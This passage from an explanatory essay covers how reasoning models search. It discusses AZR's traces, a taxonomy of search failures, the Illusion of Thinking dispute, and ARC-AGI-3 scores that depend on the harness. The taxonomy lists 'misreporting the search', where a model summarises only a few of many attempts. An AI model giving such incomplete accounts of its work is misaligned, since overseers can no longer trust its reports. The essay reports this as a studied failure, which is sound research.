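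All of these tests should account for task difficulty. AZR's proposer gets the most reward for tasks that the solver rarely gets right, so training may favour the tasks where the trace matters most. Researchers could first have the solver answer each task without writing anything. If it succeeds, a long search in the trace is probably unnecessary for that task. For tasks it solves only after writing, they could plant errors and resample sentences to find out which written steps it needs.

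## Whether the strategies hold up on larger and unfamiliar problems

The searches in AZR's printed traces are small. The model goes through ten pairs of numbers, tests three guesses or checks five examples. A model could succeed at all of these and still fail on a list of 50 numbers, or on a problem whose rules it has to discover first.

### What makes a search systematic

A systematic search follows the rules of the problem at every step, misses no candidate, and doesn't needlessly repeat one. For example, the letters A, A and B have three possible orders, AAB, ABA and BAA. Someone listing them would break the rules by writing ABB, miss a candidate by stopping after ABA, and repeat one by writing AAB twice.

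Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, formally define similar properties, which they call validity, effectiveness and necessity. Their version of the second property is weaker because a search only has to reach one solution, so a lucky first guess counts as systematic. This is reasonable for an inversion task, where one working input is enough, but not for an enumeration such as the proof that 97 is prime.

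A search that skips branches can look reliable on small problems. Suppose a solution lies at the end of $d$ two-way choices, and at each one the search keeps the right branch with probability 0.9. It finds the solution with probability $0.9^d$, which is 0.73 for three choices and 0.35 for ten. If there are $m$ solutions and the search finds or misses each one independently, the probability of finding at least one is

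$$1 - (1 - 0.9^d)^m.$$

Lu and colleagues use almost the same formula, with $d-1$ in place of $d$.

| Number of choices | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

With ten solutions, the search seems almost perfect at a depth of ten choices and fails about two times in three at 30, although it is equally likely to skip a branch at every level. A benchmark of shallow problems wouldn't reveal this weakness. The formula probably overstates how deep problems can get before results worsen, because solutions often share their first few branches, and a search that skips one of these loses several solutions at once.

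Full enumeration is much more sensitive to errors. A tree with three levels of two-way choices has seven choice points. If the search explores both branches at each point with probability 0.9, it covers the whole tree 48% of the time. A tree with ten levels has 1,023 choice points, and the chance of covering it all is practically zero.

### How models lose their way

Lu and colleagues looked for these faults in six reasoning models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces to OpenAI's o3. They used eight tasks with known solution methods:

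- counting how often an item occurs in a sequence
- finding the largest value in a window that slides along a sequence
- counting islands on a grid
- finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another
- grouping points by distance
- factorising a number
- listing every order of a list with repeated items
- making 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic

The models had to write each step in a prescribed notation, so that software could compare their traces with a correct one. This avoided relying on another language model to interpret the text, but the unfamiliar notation may have caused some mistakes. The researchers sorted the failures into eight types.

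| Group | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Leaving the problem's boundaries | Reading a character beyond the end of a string |
| | Skipping part of the search | Listing only some of the possible orders |
| | Backtracking to the wrong place | Returning to an earlier choice with the wrong items |
| Unnecessary exploration | Repeating a candidate | Trying the same sum again |
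| | Getting stuck in a loop | Alternating between two attempts until the tokens run out |
| Evaluation error | Using outdated information | Merging a point that already belongs to another group |
| | Miscalculating | Dividing a large number incorrectly |
| | Misreporting the search | Summarising only a few of many attempts |

In one example, a model had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. In the printed part of its trace, it tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 three times and got 19 each time. It eventually found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2), so training that scores only the final answer wouldn't penalise the repeats. Another model repeated the same loop 90 times and never gave an answer.

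These examples show that each kind of failure occurs, but not how often. Lu and colleagues measured how performance declined on only one task, listing the distinct orders of a list's items. They calculated the share of these orders that each model found. For example, four As and four Bs can be arranged in 70 distinct orders, so a model that finds 63 covers 90%. Coverage eventually fell for all six models as the number of orders grew, and it fell faster for the smaller ones.

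A longer list also requires a longer answer, and the three models that the researchers ran themselves were limited to 32,768 tokens per response. If each order took 20 tokens, a response could hold about 1,600 of them, but eight different items can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Poor coverage on a very large list may therefore reflect the token limit more than the quality of the search.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

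The same problem was central to a dispute in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that become harder as the number of pieces, $n$, increases. For three of the puzzles, a simple formula or a fixed number gives the length of a solution.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ moves |
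| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a line with one empty space | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the arrangement |

Researchers at Apple compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 responses of up to 64,000 tokens each for every model and puzzle size, and checked every move with a simulator.

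On small puzzles, the versions without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both versions failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, even though they were mostly well below the token limit.

Claude's traces also changed with difficulty. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the solution late. On the hardest puzzles, it never found one and often stuck with an early wrong answer.

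Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the complete algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it.

### Which objections hold up

Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments mostly revealed faults in the test. His simplest objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution, is correct. A boat that carries three people can't get more than five pairs across safely, yet the original experiments included larger groups and counted every response to those puzzles as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, states that $n$ pairs can cross in a boat that holds $k$ people only if $k \geq 4$ or $n \leq 2k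 - 1$.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version. The main result for River Crossing still holds, because most models had already failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a case that satisfies the condition.

Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. He estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes ten tokens, so a solution for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. The revised paper uses at most 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens.

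Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models chose to stop early. He cites a transcript in which a model recognises the pattern and ends its answer to avoid making it too long. This could explain some failures, but probably not most. With eight disks, the simulator found the first mistake at around move 40 of 255. A model that deliberately shortened its answer should leave it incomplete but correct up to the point where it stops.

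Small mistakes can add up over a long answer. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle right 99% of the time, it gets all 31 moves for five disks right 73% of the time, but all 255 moves for eight disks right only 8% of the time. Its accuracy would appear to collapse even though its skill on each move stayed the same.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated errors as the cause of the collapse by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. The collapse remained, so random sampling wasn't the main cause. But the model's most likely move can also be wrong, so errors could still have accumulated. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 did better with random sampling, collapsing at 30 blocks instead of four.

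Claude made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing. Accumulated errors can't easily explain such an early mistake. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, a puzzle's familiarity matters as well as its size, and a successful search on one puzzle is weak evidence that a model can search in general.

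Lawsen's objection to Blocks World also stands. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution can be extremely hard, even though it is fairly easy to find one that is nearly as short. Some models may therefore have worked on a harder problem than the one the researchers scored. The revised paper's response to critics doesn't address this.

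Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The solution is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Shojaee and colleagues make this point to defend not letting models use code.

The two experiments therefore measure different skills. Tower of Hanoi requires no search once a model knows the method, because each move follows from the last. The models seem to have known the method but had trouble carrying it out by hand. AZR requires both search and accurate execution, so on a large inversion task a model could choose good guesses and still fail because it simulates them incorrectly.

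All these results come from models that newer systems have far surpassed, so the problem sizes at which the older models failed don't show the limits of models from late 2026.

### Discovering the rules through action

The puzzles in this dispute come with complete rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark that withholds the rules and the goal. The earlier ARC puzzles only show pairs of grids, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to act in a game-like environment to find out how it works. The player can therefore run the kind of test that AZR's solver can't run on induction tasks.

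People solved all 135 environments without instructions, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. At the launch in March 2026, the best model in the article scored 0.37%. The benchmark's score depends on how many actions a model needs, so finishing a level isn't enough for full marks. For each level, the score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2,$$

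with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is ten scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players.

The score penalizes blind trial and error in the environment but doesn't count reasoning, so a model can go through hundreds of possibilities in its trace before it acts. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model needed little search.

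### How much memory matters

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, the software that connects the model to the environment, and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

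| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large one with the Standard harness, although the model did better there with no reasoning than with low effort. Memory is a likely reason for the gap between the two columns. A model that forgets why it rejected a possibility may try it again, which is one of the failures Lu and colleagues found. Astra evidently could infer the rules and plan its actions, but it was much less reliable when it had to decide what to write down.

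The difference also makes comparisons between models risky. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score came from the Standard harness, according to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in which TNW acknowledges that its own coverage made the same comparison.

OpenAI had already objected to that 7.8%. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarises older context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the resulting score as 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official score, but OpenAI claimed only a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same environments.

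François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to every user but not harnesses built for the benchmark. People can supply much of the strategy through such a harness, as they did in an earlier test. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on an environment the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Newer scores

Several models have since come close to or passed Astra's higher score. These figures are from ARC Prize's *Results* in November 2026. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are the earlier benchmarks that use pairs of grids.

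| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The list doesn't specify the harness for each score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 reached 100% with a provider adapter, so its score should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, not Astra's 62.7%.

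Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the two older benchmarks but differ by about 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses might explain some of this gap. Still, a model that can find a rule in a set of examples may be unable to choose actions that reveal a rule.

### Plans and searches in Astra's games

In the recorded games, Astra wrote plans in its notes, using a shorthand it invented for the state of each environment and the actions it intended to take. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms, similar to a plan comment in code. ARC Prize chose these examples, and they don't show whether Astra would have acted differently without the notes.

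With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The original scoring was stricter because it compared models with the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people, but it now reports that the strongest models generally act about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

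In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Searching a large space this way is much more reliable than searching within a written trace, as AZR's solver must, because a correct search program keeps track of which branches it has tried and which remain. But the PRO-LONG results measure the model and its tools together, and the people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools.

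### Why high scores don't show that a strategy was untaught

ARC Prize publishes official scores only for environments that it keeps at least partly private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that this reduces the risk that models succeed because they have already seen the tasks. Privacy can't prevent developers from training a model on similar tasks, though.

Claude Opus 5 illustrates the problem. In July 2026, it scored 30.2%, almost four times the previous official record, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public and hasn't explained the improvement. Anthropic could have had annotators label useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in similar games, and used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and planning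 directly, though there is no proof that it did.

Results from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, suggest that Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 carried over only partly to other games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In a game with a less familiar combination of rules, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, although the benchmark can't show what was in the training data.

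The environments also leave out much of what makes real problems difficult. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's scores prove general intelligence.

The leading systems show that language models can now plan, search and infer unfamiliar rules at a high level, at least in small, orderly worlds. We can't tell where these abilities came from, because the developers haven't published the demonstrations, rewards and prompts used in training. AZR's training method is public, but the searches published from it are small.

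Lu and colleagues' listing task could help fill this gap. Researchers could give the same lists to AZR and the Qwen model it started from, increasing the number of orders from three to 70. At 20 tokens each, 70 orders would take only about 1,400 tokens, so length wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Software could then count the invalid, missing and repeated orders. If AZR's coverage fell more slowly than Qwen's as the lists grew, its training would have made the search more systematic.
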